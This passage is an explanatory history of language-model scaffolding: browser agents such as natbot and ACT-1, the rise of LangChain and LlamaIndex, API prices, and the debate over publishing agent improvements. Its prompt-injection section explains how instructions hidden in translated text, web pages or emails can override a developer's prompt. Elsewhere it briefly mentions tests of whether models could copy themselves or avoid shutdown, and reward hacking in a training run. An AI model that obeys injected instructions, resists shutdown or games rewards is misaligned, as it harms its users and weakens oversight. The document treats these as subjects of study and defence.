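Longer context windows offer another way to avoid the wrong turns, because the model can read all the summaries before choosing a branch. VectifyAI's *Agentic Retrieval* describes PageIndex, a product that puts a document's whole table of contents into the prompt as a tree. All 110 summaries in the earlier example would total about 41,000 tokens, which is ten times GPT-3's window but a small part of a current one.

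### Agents that search for themselves

An agent can use an embedding index as one of its tools and rephrase its query when the first results are poor. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) gave a ReAct-style agent such an index. Using Claude Opus 4.5, the agent scored 4.9 points higher than the index alone on business documents and 12.5 points higher on BRIGHT. A mathematical problem and the theorem that solves it may have few words in common, so a similarity search misses the connection. A model that understands the problem can search for the theorem.

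For each question, the agent took 107 seconds on average instead of 0.67 and used 764,000 input tokens, twice the size of the entire 1,000-chunk collection. The token count is presumably this high in large part because the agent rereads its record at every step.

Other agents don't use an index. They search the original files for exact words or patterns with grep, a standard command-line program, and open whatever looks useful. A different paper also called *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that agents with such tools clearly outperformed strong conventional search systems on several benchmarks.

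Sen and colleagues compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long records of conversations. When the results went straight into the prompt, grep was more accurate in all ten combinations of model and scaffolding, though the smallest gap was only two questions (76.7 against 75.0 percent). When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, embedding search was more accurate in five of the ten. In the researchers' own scaffolding, every run began with 15 results from embedding search, so the grep scores from that scaffolding do not measure what an agent can do without an index.

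The size of the collection also matters. Onyx's *File Search vs Hybrid Search* describes a test with about 510,000 documents, in which the share of relevant documents that agents found with file search fell by 24 percentage points. The agents got too many matches, so they narrowed their search patterns and missed relevant documents. The share stayed steady when they used a combination of embedding and keyword search. Onyx sells search software, but its explanation is plausible and fits Liu's view that scale would keep indexes useful.

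His company has nevertheless changed its focus. LlamaIndex now says that general-purpose frameworks matter less than they did, because coding agents can write the connecting code themselves, and that agents with good file tools outperform simple embedding search. It still maintains the free library, but its main business is software that turns PDFs and other complicated files into text that models can use. LlamaIndex's *Announcing Retrieval Harness* introduces a product that gives agents embedding and keyword search for a first pass and file-style commands for following up on the results.

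## Operating a web browser: a prompted script and Adept's trained model

ReAct and GPT Index fetched text for a model to read. To book a table or update a customer record, a program also has to find the right box on a web page, type into it and press a button. Two systems for doing this appeared in September 2022. On 14 September Adept, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had trained a model called ACT-1 to use software. On 29 September Nat Friedman created a public repository for natbot, a short script that used an unmodified GPT-3 to operate a browser.

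### How natbot turned a page into a list

GPT-3 could read only text, and the source code of an ordinary web page could easily exceed its context window, so natbot gave it a much shorter description of the page. In *nat/natbot*, Willison (2022) called the script an "extremely devious hack" the next day and recommended reading its prompt.

The script opened pages with Playwright, a library that lets a program control a browser. LangChain later offered a version that it describes as heavily influenced by natbot. That version reads a page as follows:

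1. It gets a snapshot from the browser that lists every element on the page, with its position, its text and whether it responds to clicks.
2. It discards scripts, styling and anything outside the visible part of the page.
3. It attaches the text inside a link or button to that link or button, and drops most elements that have no text.
4. It labels what remains as a link, button, input, image or plain text, numbers each item and stores the position of its centre.

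In simplified form, Google's home page becomes:

```
<link id=1>Gmail</link>
<input id=2 alt="Search"></input>
<button id=3>(Google Search)</button>
```

In the copy on Hugging Face, the prompt combines this list with the objective, the page's address and the model's previous command. The model outputs one of five commands, and the script carries it out.

| Command | What the script does |
|---|---|
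| SCROLL UP | Moves up by the height of the window |
| SCROLL DOWN | Moves down by the height of the window |
| CLICK 3 | Clicks the mouse at the stored centre of element 3 |
| TYPE 2 "text" | Clicks element 2, then types the text |
| TYPESUBMIT 2 "text" | Does the same, then presses Enter |

The prompt also has three solved examples. In one, the objective is to find a two-bedroom house in Anchorage for under $750,000, and the correct command types "anchorage redfin" into Google's search box. Google's home page doesn't mention Redfin, a property site. For a new objective, GPT-3 had to supply the name of a useful site itself.

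None of the five commands ended the task, so a person or other code had to decide when to stop. LangChain's version also cut the page text to 4,500 characters and kept only the last command, so a model asked to book the cheaper of two hotels would no longer have the first price when it opened the second hotel's page. ReAct, by contrast, kept a record of the whole run.

The clicking code also appears to have had a bug. LangChain's version measures an element's position from the top of the page, but Playwright measures mouse positions from the top of the window. After one SCROLL DOWN, nearly every click would land below the visible area even if GPT-3 chose the right element, and no change to the prompt would fix this.

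### What Adept showed

Adept introduced its model in *ACT-1* (2022) as a large Transformer, the same general type of neural network as GPT-3, trained to use digital tools. A Chrome extension connected it to the browser. At each step, the model received a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, which Adept had designed to work across websites. It chose its actions from the interface elements on the page and could click, type and scroll.

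In the best-known video, a user asks for a house in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000. Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes how the model changes the settings on Redfin until a matching house appears. In another video, one sentence replaces what Adept said could be ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program companies use to track customers. The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* also describes ACT-1 finding a refrigerator for under $1,000 on Craigslist and contacting the seller through Gmail.

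In the spreadsheet video, ACT-1 adds a column with an error in it, the user types a hint about the right formula, and the model fixes the column. Adept called the model "highly coachable" because one piece of feedback was enough, but it did not say in the announcement whether the model would retain the correction the next day. If the hint was only added to the model's input, the weights stayed the same, and coaching ACT-1 was the same kind of thing as adding a sentence to GPT-3's prompt.

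| | natbot | ACT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unmodified GPT-3 | A Transformer that Adept trained to use software |
| What the model received | A numbered text list of visible elements | A custom rendering of the visible page |
| What carried out its actions | A Python script | A Chrome extension |
| Where its skill with browsers came from | Instructions, three examples and GPT-3's general knowledge | Training |

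The Chrome extension is scaffolding by the definition used so far, since ACT-1 could not see a page or click on anything without it. The two designs differ in how their developers could improve them at a task. Friedman could add an example to natbot's prompt, while Adept could train ACT-1 on more examples and change its weights.

### The case for each design

natbot was far cheaper to build. Its repository holds less than 7 kilobytes, according to Ecosyste.ms, and a full GPT-3 prompt cost about 8 cents in 2022. A task of ten steps would have cost less than a dollar, even with the settings that LangChain suggested, under which GPT-3 wrote ten candidate commands at every step.

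Adept, by contrast, had raised $65 million by April 2022 and had a team of nine. Motamedi (2022), writing for one of its investors in *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, said the company would train its system on every available software tool. That autumn, co-founder Kelsey Szot told an Oracle conference that Adept had worked with Oracle to build a cluster of thousands of graphics processors (VentureBeat, 2022).

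The prompted design was cheap enough for hobbyists to try. Yihui He, a computer-vision researcher new to language models, built a browser agent with GPT-3 and described it in *ActGPT*. Another project on GitHub used basic prompts from He's code and took from Friedman the idea of having GPT-3 pick elements from a simplified page. Its author also named Adept as an inspiration, but Adept had offered only videos of ACT-1, with no code to reuse.

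The argument for training was about reliability. He thought browsing was hard for a language model because it had never trained on it. He therefore had GPT-3 write browser-automation code, since it had seen plenty of code, and it could locate elements on a page with a notation he had not taught it. This helps a model click on page elements, but not know where a particular company keeps a setting in Salesforce. A prompt has room for only a few such facts, whereas a model can learn many more in training. Karpas and colleagues had made a similar case for training models to use calculators.

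Prompting also let natbot users switch to a better OpenAI model the day it was released. Adept had to train its own models and compete with much richer laboratories to keep them up to date.

In *natbot*, Friedman listed possible improvements, including prompt chaining, support for several tabs, and a recorder that would collect human feedback to supply better examples. Recordings of people using websites are also useful training data, so the recorder would have moved natbot slightly towards Adept's approach.

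### Sped-up videos and a missing post

Adept's evidence for ACT-1 was a set of videos, which it said it had sped up. It published no success rates and did not describe the training data or the size of the model. The videos show that ACT-1 could complete these tasks at least once, which was impressive in 2022, but not how often it failed. If a model completes a task 30 percent of the time, a team that records ten attempts has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one video of a success.

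Adept could have reported scores on two existing tests of web agents, MiniWoB++, with 125 tasks, and WebShop, with 12,087 (ServiceNow, 2024). Yao and colleagues published WebShop results for ReAct a month after Adept's announcement.

In its September 2022 announcement of ACT-1, Adept promised a much more detailed technical post but never published one on its blog. The next post listed there, from January 2023, is about FlashAttention, a way to train Transformers faster on long texts, and none of the later posts is a technical account of ACT-1.

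Friedman published no success rate either, and his evidence was also a demonstration on Twitter. Unlike with Adept's model, anyone with an OpenAI account could run natbot and find out how well it worked.

### Adept after ACT-1

Investors kept funding Adept despite the lack of measurements. It raised another $350 million in March 2023, bringing its total to more than $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

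In November 2023 Adept opened access to Workflows, a tool that ran on a new model, ACT-2. According to Adept (2023), ACT-2 received the screen as pixels and acted through coordinates and keystrokes, instead of choosing from a page's elements. It could therefore use software whose controls do not appear in the page's code. Bing Maps, for example, draws its map as a single picture, so a script like natbot's would find no roads or markers to number.

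Adept warned that Workflows often needed careful prompting, but reported that its business customers had more than 95 percent reliability. It did not define that figure. If it refers to whole workflows, each action in a ten-action workflow would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. Adept attributed the result to working directly with customers to set up their workflows, so the figure reflects that effort as well as the model's skill.

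Much of that effort went into scaffolding. Workflows represented a task as a series of actions such as "click" and "type", which a user could test one at a time. Adept, which was founded to train a model to act, also designed a scripting language that let customers write chains for more complicated cases. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor* explains that a script could query the model about the screen, store the answer as a variable and use it in an "if" statement.

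In January 2024 Adept (2024) introduced Fuyu-Heavy, a text and image model designed for agents, and this time it published scores. On MMMU, which tests models with questions about images, Fuyu-Heavy scored 48.3 and Google's Gemini Pro scored 47.9. Adept wrote that it internally measured how useful its models were for agents, but it released none of those results.

Five months later Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders, and licensed the company's technology. About 20 employees stayed. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* (2024) quotes Adept as saying that continuing to build general models would have required "significant attention on fundraising". Adept's problem was therefore at least partly the cost of training its own models, which natbot did not need to do.

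At Amazon, Luan led a laboratory that released Nova Act, a model and toolkit for browser agents, in March 2025. He left in February 2026, after three of the other four co-founders had left. According to *Agents, codebases, and teams* (Khandelwal, 2026), Amazon closed the laboratory in July 2026. Amazon still offers Nova Act.

### How newer agents learn and how researchers score them

LatestLY's *David Luan Resigns* reports that Luan wrote that his group at Amazon had used reinforcement learning to scale up training methods from Adept. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. The agent can learn from its own mistakes without a person demonstrating every click, but it needs practice websites and a way to check whether each attempt succeeded.

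Luan also said that Nova Act had reached the top of REALBench, a leaderboard that compares agents on a shared test. Adept offered no such comparison for ACT-1. A ranking alone doesn't show how often the agent completes its tasks.

Scoring is difficult on live websites, where prices and pages change and a task can have several acceptable results. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) automated the judging with a method that agreed with human judges 85.3 percent of the time. If the human judges were always right and the automatic judge erred equally often on successes and failures, an agent that completed 90 percent of tasks would score 78 percent, and one that completed 60 percent would score 57 percent. The test would still rank them correctly but would shrink a 30-point lead to 21 points.

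### What survived from 2022

natbot's numbered list is still in use. ServiceNow's slides from 2024 show an agent that fills in a form with the command `fill('14', 'Enola')`, which natbot would have written as `TYPE 14 "Enola"`. The prompt for Browser Use, a newer tool for browser agents, lets the model interact only with elements that have a number and normally lists only the visible ones, according to the copy in Glama's *system prompt*. It adds a screenshot with the same numbers drawn on it and tells the model to treat the picture as the truth about the page. A number is an easy target, since the model can't miss a button by a few pixels, while the picture supplies the layout and images that natbot threw away.

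LangChain's version limited page text to 4,500 characters and kept only one previous command, which made sense only for a model with a small context window. The danger of letting a model control a browser has outlasted those limits. LangChain warns in its security note that its browser chain can open local files and pages on a company's internal network, and any hostile page it opens can attempt prompt injection.

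Adept was right that models would need training to act, but it later replaced its first way of connecting a model to a browser, with ACT-2 using pixels and coordinates instead of page elements. Luan has claimed that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". GeekWire reported that two co-founders were at Meta, one was at Databricks and one was still at Amazon, which supports a smaller claim.

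Prompting and training are also no longer alternatives in the way they were in 2022. A developer can put a natbot-style list into the prompt of a model already trained to use tools. With Nova Act, developers combine plain-language instructions with Python code, and a model that Amazon trained for the purpose operates the browser.

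## How the techniques spread beyond the large laboratories

Nat Friedman could build natbot without training a model because OpenAI charged by the token for access to GPT-3. A programmer sent text to OpenAI's programming interface, or API, and OpenAI's computers ran the model and sent text back. LangChain's October 2022 README lists two extra setup steps for OpenAI users: installing OpenAI's Python package and storing an API key. The rest was prompts and ordinary code, which anyone could copy from a paper, a tweet or GitHub.

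### Access and price

OpenAI opened GPT-3 gradually, starting with a free private beta in mid-2020 and charging from 1 October that year. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* lists a small free trial and paid plans from $100 a month for 2 million tokens. New developers had to join a waiting list until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI removed it in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). By then, eleven months before LangChain existed, tens of thousands of developers were using the API.

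OpenAI said better safeguards had made the wider access possible. It reviewed applications before they went live, monitored them for misuse and banned uses such as spam, malware and political campaigning. Programmers outside the company could write any scaffolding they liked, but every call to the model still went through OpenAI.

On 1 September 2022 OpenAI cut the price of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, by two thirds, as Angela (2022) announced in *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*. New users also got $18 of free credit, according to Analytics India Magazine (2022). On 1 March 2023 OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Willison noted in *OpenAI* that it cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, until then the most powerful GPT-3 model. *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributed the low price to a 90 percent fall in OpenAI's costs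 since December.

LangChain's *Token Usage Tracking* records that the agent query about an actress's partner, which involved two web searches and a calculation, used 1,465 tokens in total. The table shows what that run would cost at prices from different dates. The last row uses the prices for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). That row gives a range because OpenAI charges more for output than for input, and LangChain's total does not separate them.

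| Date | Model | Price per 1,000 tokens | Cost of the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | GPT-3, on the $100 plan | 5 cents | 7.3 cents |
| August 2022 | Davinci | 6 cents | 8.8 cents |
| September 2022 | Davinci | 2 cents | 2.9 cents |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2 cents | 0.3 cents |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.02 cents in, 0.12 cents out | 0.03 to 0.18 cents |

At the September 2022 price, the free credit paid for about 600 such queries. The web searches used a separate service with its own key, so the table does not include their cost.

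Training a model was far more expensive. In September 2022 Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, estimated that training a model of GPT-3's quality would cost about $450,000, enough for about 15 million of these queries. That figure was probably low, because their company, MosaicML, sold training services and the estimate covered a single run of a 30-billion-parameter model that they had not yet finished training. They expected the model to match GPT-3 because a formula fitted to earlier models implied that it would predict text about as well. Most people who answered their online poll had guessed more than $1 million.

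### From paper to package in three weeks

Ofir Press announced Self-Ask on Twitter on 4 October 2022, in a post that The Decoder reproduces. The ReAct paper went online on 6 October, and the Self-Ask paper followed a day later. Harrison Chase included Self-Ask in the first release of LangChain on 24 October and added ReAct two days later. Jerry Liu published GPT Tree Index, which was built on LangChain, on 5 November.

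| What spread | First public | Packaged or reused | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley Goodside's prompt for doing maths in Python | 10 September | In LangChain, 24 October | 44 days |
| natbot | 29 September | In LangChain, by 25 October | 26 days |
| Self-Ask | 4 October | In LangChain, 24 October | 20 days |
| ReAct | 6 October | In LangChain, 26 October | 20 days |
| LangChain | 24 October | In GPT Tree Index, 5 November | 12 days |

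Google published its blog post about ReAct, by Yao and a colleague, on 8 November, 13 days after Chase packaged the method. Liu listed both papers as related work in the README for his index and linked to LangChain for an example of Self-Ask.

These lags end with the first public code, which was sometimes a draft. Chase noted in his LangChain commit for ReAct that he still had to think about whether part of the design made sense.

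Earlier work had taken much longer to reach a library. Wu and colleagues posted *AI Chains* in October 2021, but LangChain had no general way to join chains in sequence until 21 November 2022, more than 13 months later. Chase credited projects he had seen on Twitter, so this delay is not strictly comparable with ReAct's. Access to models probably explains some of the difference. Wu and colleagues used LaMDA, which people outside Google could not use, and GPT-3 still had a waiting list when their paper appeared. ReAct's main tests also used a private Google model, PaLM, but the method needed only a prompt and a loop, and it worked on GPT-3 too.

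The ideas often came from laboratories and universities, as ReAct did. OpenAI's WebGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's BlenderBot 3 could look up answers on the internet before LangChain existed, as The Decoder pointed out at the time. Outsiders gained a way to build similar systems without training a model. They also contributed their own methods, including Goodside's prompt and Friedman's script.

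### What the adoption figures count

The most quoted measure of LangChain's growth is its number of GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. LangChain had 5,000 stars in February 2023 and 18,000 that April. The Latent Space podcast hosts put the count above 60,000 in September 2023, and it had reached 96,000 by December 2024.

Chase reported that total downloads rose from 20 million to more than 130 million in the year to October 2024, and that the number of applications built with the library rose from 30,000 to 132,000. In early 2024, the investor Huang had reported an intermediate figure of more than 50,000 applications in *Partnering with LangChain*.

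GPT Index, by then called LlamaIndex, was smaller. It had 600,000 downloads a month in the autumn of 2023, according to Latent Space, and nearly 900,000 by November. LlamaIndex also reported that nearly 3,000 open-source projects depended on the library.

A star takes one click and does not show that the person ever ran the code. Downloads overstate the number of users, because a company's servers may download a library again each time they rebuild a program. LangChain had 28 million downloads a month in December 2024, about 210 for each of the 132,000 applications Chase had counted two months earlier, and many of those downloads were presumably automatic. The download figures are also hard to reconcile. An increase of 110 million over a year averages 9 million a month, a third of the December figure, so either growth was very fast at the end or the two sources counted different things.

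Dependent projects are a better measure, since somebody had to write code that used the library, but the count includes abandoned experiments and leaves out private software. None of these numbers measures satisfaction. Max Woolf, for example, downloaded LangChain and gave up on it after a month.

### The effect of ChatGPT

LangChain was 37 days old and GPT Index was 25 days old when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT therefore can't have been the reason people invented these tools, but it was a major reason so many people used them.

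ChatGPT brought LangChain its first wave of developers. Liu's announcement of his index got about 330 likes on Twitter. LlamaIndex first appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects in January 2023, but Latent Space dates the real growth of its community to around February.

ChatGPT created demand for similar chatbots that could work with people's own documents. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT's model through the API for three months after the launch, so anyone building such a chatbot had to use an older GPT-3 model. LangChain and GPT Index already supplied code for this, which made the work quicker.

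LangChain's GitHub stars more than tripled between February and April 2023, but it is unclear how much of this growth was due to the framework itself. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and cut the price of a call by 90 percent, and either change might have attracted programmers.

Auto-GPT appeared at the end of that month. Its creator, Toran Bruce Richards, had never released an open-source project before, according to Latent Space. The user gave Auto-GPT a goal, and it repeatedly called GPT-4 to divide the goal into tasks and carry them out. It was an agent loop like those of 2022, with a stronger model and much less human direction. It became famous within weeks, although it often got stuck or strayed from the task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that both LangChain and Auto-GPT had become popular before they worked in practice.

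### Prompt injection spread with the method

A program that calls a language model normally joins the developer's instructions to other text, such as a passage to translate. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, in which nothing reliably separates the instructions from the text they apply to. If the passage contains its own instruction, the model may follow it instead of the developer's.

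Goodside demonstrated this on GPT-3 on 11 September 2022. His translation prompt still failed after he added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form and a vulnerable program runs it.

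Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison wanted the same for language models. One OpenAI model accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, but text in the input field could still take control. By April 2023 he thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models were built. A second model used to detect attacks has a similar weakness, because it also has to read the attacker's text. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat several other kinds of attack but had no reliable answer to prompt injection.

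The first public victim was a recruitment start-up. On 15 September it launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its hidden instructions and make threats. This was embarrassing but did little harm, because the bot could only write tweets.

Two features of scaffolding made the problem more serious. The first was that programs could take in text from people other than their users. Someone who types a hostile instruction into a plain text box mostly affects their own session. But when a program reads web pages or emails, anyone who writes one can leave an instruction for the model without having access to the program. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and showed that it worked against Bing's chatbot and code-completion tools.

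A model that can only answer will at worst give a bad answer, but one with tools may also act on it by sending a message or running a command. Chains can carry an injected instruction from one step to the next, since each output becomes part of a later prompt.

Willison named prompt injection six weeks before LangChain's first release. Better code could not have kept the problem out of the library, because filling in a prompt template joins text in the way that causes it. LangChain later made its math chain safer by changing what the chain could run. Prompt injection had no equivalent fix, and developers could only limit what a model could do after an injection. Meanwhile, the frameworks kept making it easier to bring in outside text. A contest in February 2023 produced more than 50 new data loaders for LlamaIndex.

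### The argument over sharing better scaffolding

By 2023 people who worried about powerful AI disagreed about whether it was wise to publish improvements to agents, or even detailed tests of them. Christiano favoured openness and remarked that the other side had mostly not written its arguments out. The case for holding back goes roughly like this:

1. What a model can do depends partly on the code around it.
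2. Before releasing a model, its developer can test it only with the scaffolding that the developer has or can think of.
3. Other people can write better scaffolding afterwards, and nobody can recall it once it is public.
4. A published improvement may therefore give every user of the model abilities that its developer never tested and can't take back. The publicity also attracts investment, which leaves less time to prepare for more dangerous systems.
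5. People who discover such improvements should therefore be slow to publish them.

Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, she described writing "a small amount of code" to turn a language model into something more like an agent, which could run programs. Her team then tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

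Those tests also partly answer the second premise. Barnes's team wanted to know what people could get a model to do by any means, including fine-tuning. If a model fails even after training for the task, a cleverer prompt is less likely to make it succeed. The fourth premise was too strong for GPT-3, because OpenAI kept some control over the abilities. An agent stops working if the company that runs the model refuses its calls. This safeguard works only if the company notices the misuse and the user has no comparable model to switch to.

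#### Christiano's case for openness

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) at the request of Barnes's team but spoke only for himself. He made two largely separate arguments, one about agents and one about information.

The argument about agents began with oversight, since people can read the steps of an agent made of language model calls and understand what each step does. Christiano thought it was safer to reach a given level of ability with good scaffolding around a weaker model than with a stronger model trained as a single opaque system. Ought had made a similar case for visible steps a year earlier.

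He also argued that early work on agents would slow later progress by using up the easy improvements. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, many easy improvements would be left for someone to make later, all at once, when the models were more dangerous. He called this an overhang.

He put rough numbers on this. Suppose that work on agents brings AI forward by one day now and gives back *r* days later, and that a later day is worth *v* times as much as a present one for making AI safe. The net gain, in present days, is

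*rv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5, though he was sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9. For technical research he put *v* at about 2, because researchers would by then have more realistic systems to study. With those values the gain is zero. He expected *v* to be higher for policy, and if it were 4 the gain would be one day. If *r* is 0, one day is lost whatever *v* is. He therefore called the sign ambiguous. Counting the benefits for oversight, he tentatively thought faster progress on agents was good, but he would have hesitated to speed it up on purpose.

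Christiano argued separately that publishing what agents can do would make developers and governments less likely to be taken by surprise. Developers who underestimate a model will take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to abilities they can see. Publishing would also speed up progress, but Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm. Outsiders would learn the most, because people already building these systems had a good sense of what the systems could do.

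He also doubted that secrecy would achieve much. He wrote that several people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release, and that different groups had likewise developed tools like LangChain and Auto-GPT several times. The dates from autumn 2022 fit this view. One person working nights and weekends packaged the methods from two new papers in three weeks, and someone else could have done it just as easily if he had not.

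Some critics disputed the claim about oversight because they expected laboratories to train agents from start to finish with reinforcement learning, which would not encourage agents to keep to steps that people could follow. Others doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding once dangerous abilities became visible. Without such a plan, an early warning would be less useful than Christiano thought.

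#### How the two views look in 2026

The critics were largely right about training. Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, search and operate browsers. Christiano had written that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. The Google training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning is evidence against relying on that. It also partly supports his side, because the model had disclosed most of its hacks before the penalty.

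His argument about surprise is harder to judge. Researchers now routinely publish tests of agents, including comparisons of different scaffolds around the same model, but nobody can observe how governments and companies would have behaved without them.

The third premise has become more serious for the advocates of restraint than it was in 2022. Axios reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who runs such a model on their own computers needs no API key, so its developer can't review the application or cut off access. Coding agents can now write much of the connecting code, so keeping scaffolding secret would do little about this, and the decision whether to release the weights matters more.

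## How much capability composition added, and how much lasted

The case for keeping scaffolding secret depends on scaffolding making models considerably more capable. To test this, a researcher has to keep a model's weights fixed and give it the same tasks with and without the scaffolding. The gain can be measured as the difference in score, or as the extra training the plain model would need to reach the same score. If scaffolding is a capability multiplier, the gain should be large, and it should remain when the plain model gets as much computing time.

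### Turning a score into training compute

Five points on one test may be harder to gain than ten on another, so Davidson and colleagues converted gains into training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. Suppose a technique improves a model trained with compute *C*. If a model without the technique would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute.

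Davidson and colleagues mostly derived lower bounds from published results and ran no experiments. On the GSM8K word problems, for example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9 percent without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute (540 ÷ 62). The smaller model still did better, so the gain from the prompt was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute.

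A point estimate needs an assumption about how scores rise with compute, and the simplest is that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In one example, training a verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution, instead of only on final answers, raised accuracy on a maths benchmark from 52 to 60 percent. With the ordinary verifier, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 72 percent, 20 points more than the smaller model. The better verifier therefore produced 8/20 of the improvement that the extra compute did, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8.

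The same assumption gives a very different answer for chain-of-thought prompting. Without the prompt, the larger PaLM model scored 8.3 points more than the smaller one. The prompt raised the smaller model's score by 20.3 points, which would correspond to about 200 times the compute, not 9. For the larger model's 39-point improvement, the formula gives about 26,000 times. These estimates are high mainly because extra size added little to the score without the prompt. Davidson and colleagues got 1.2 million in one case and doubted that the formula fitted such data.

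The table gives some of their main estimates. The last column compares the cost of running the model with and without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
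| LATS, an agent that explores a tree of attempts | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | A separate verifier | About 200 times |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use five tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | The model itself | About the same |
| WebGPT | Over 13 on answering questions | The model itself | About the same |

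Toolformer and WebGPT changed the model's weights, so their gains came from training as well as from the tools. LATS is the clearest case of scaffolding in the table. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, although Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train. But LATS tries five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each option, for a total of up to 80 calls. That much computation is worthwhile for an occasional hard problem but not for a service that answers millions of easy questions.

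Davidson and colleagues warned that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own method looks best. Google had undertrained the largest PaLM for its size, which inflates the figure for chain-of-thought prompting. Newer models showed smaller gains. Two techniques that each have a gain of 10 probably don't give a gain of 100 together, because both may fix the same mistakes. For many agents the ratio is meaningless, because a model without tools can't click a button, however much it is trained.

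### Computation, information and latent ability

When a model's weights are fixed, a gain can come from extra computation, from information that a tool supplies, or from better use of an ability the model already had. Only the last kind can clearly be called "latent". For example, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 classified film reviews far better with a different cutoff, which required no extra calls or outside facts. A vote among 40 answers is a borderline case, because the right answer was already the model's most likely one but the program needed 40 calls to find it. A search engine supplies facts that were not in the model, though the model may already have had the skill to search for them.

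Tools can also supply the answer itself. When Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, 71 percent of early attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Otherwise the scores would have measured how well the agents could find the solution online.

A researcher can isolate the latent part by giving the plain model the same information and letting it use as many tokens as the scaffolded one. Debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, shows why this control matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies of such multi-agent systems. In one of them, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate among five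 agents 71.5 percent, and a plain vote among the five agents' initial answers 74.7 percent. Debate beat a single answer by 4.5 points, but the discussion took more computation than the vote and made the result about 3 points worse.

Across the studies, in 123 comparisons that also tested repeated sampling, multi-agent systems beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also take several samples.

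A vote among five answers still uses far fewer tokens than the debate. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the number of single answers that would use the same number of tokens is

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the share of a call's tokens that the model writes itself. For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (*r* = ½), this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. To show that debate helps, a researcher would have to beat a vote among 20 answers. To show that it doesn't, a cheaper baseline that does equally well is enough.

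When every agent receives the same prompt, their discussion can add computation but not information. It could add information if each agent held different evidence. Suppose there are three lamps, each agent knows whether a different one is on, and the question is whether an odd number are on. The agents can answer only by combining what all three know. Agents may still fail to share what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for multiple-choice questions between agents, the agents' debates did worse than guessing among the four options.

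Matching the tokens two systems use is hard in practice. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports tests in which a single agent and a sequence of agents had the same budget for hidden reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 55.1 percent and the sequence 50.7. With 100 tokens, the single agent scored 33.3 percent and the sequence 46.2. But at that budget the sequence also wrote 527 words of visible text, compared with the single agent's 138, so it may have done more of its reasoning outside the budget.

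### Do better models absorb scaffolding?

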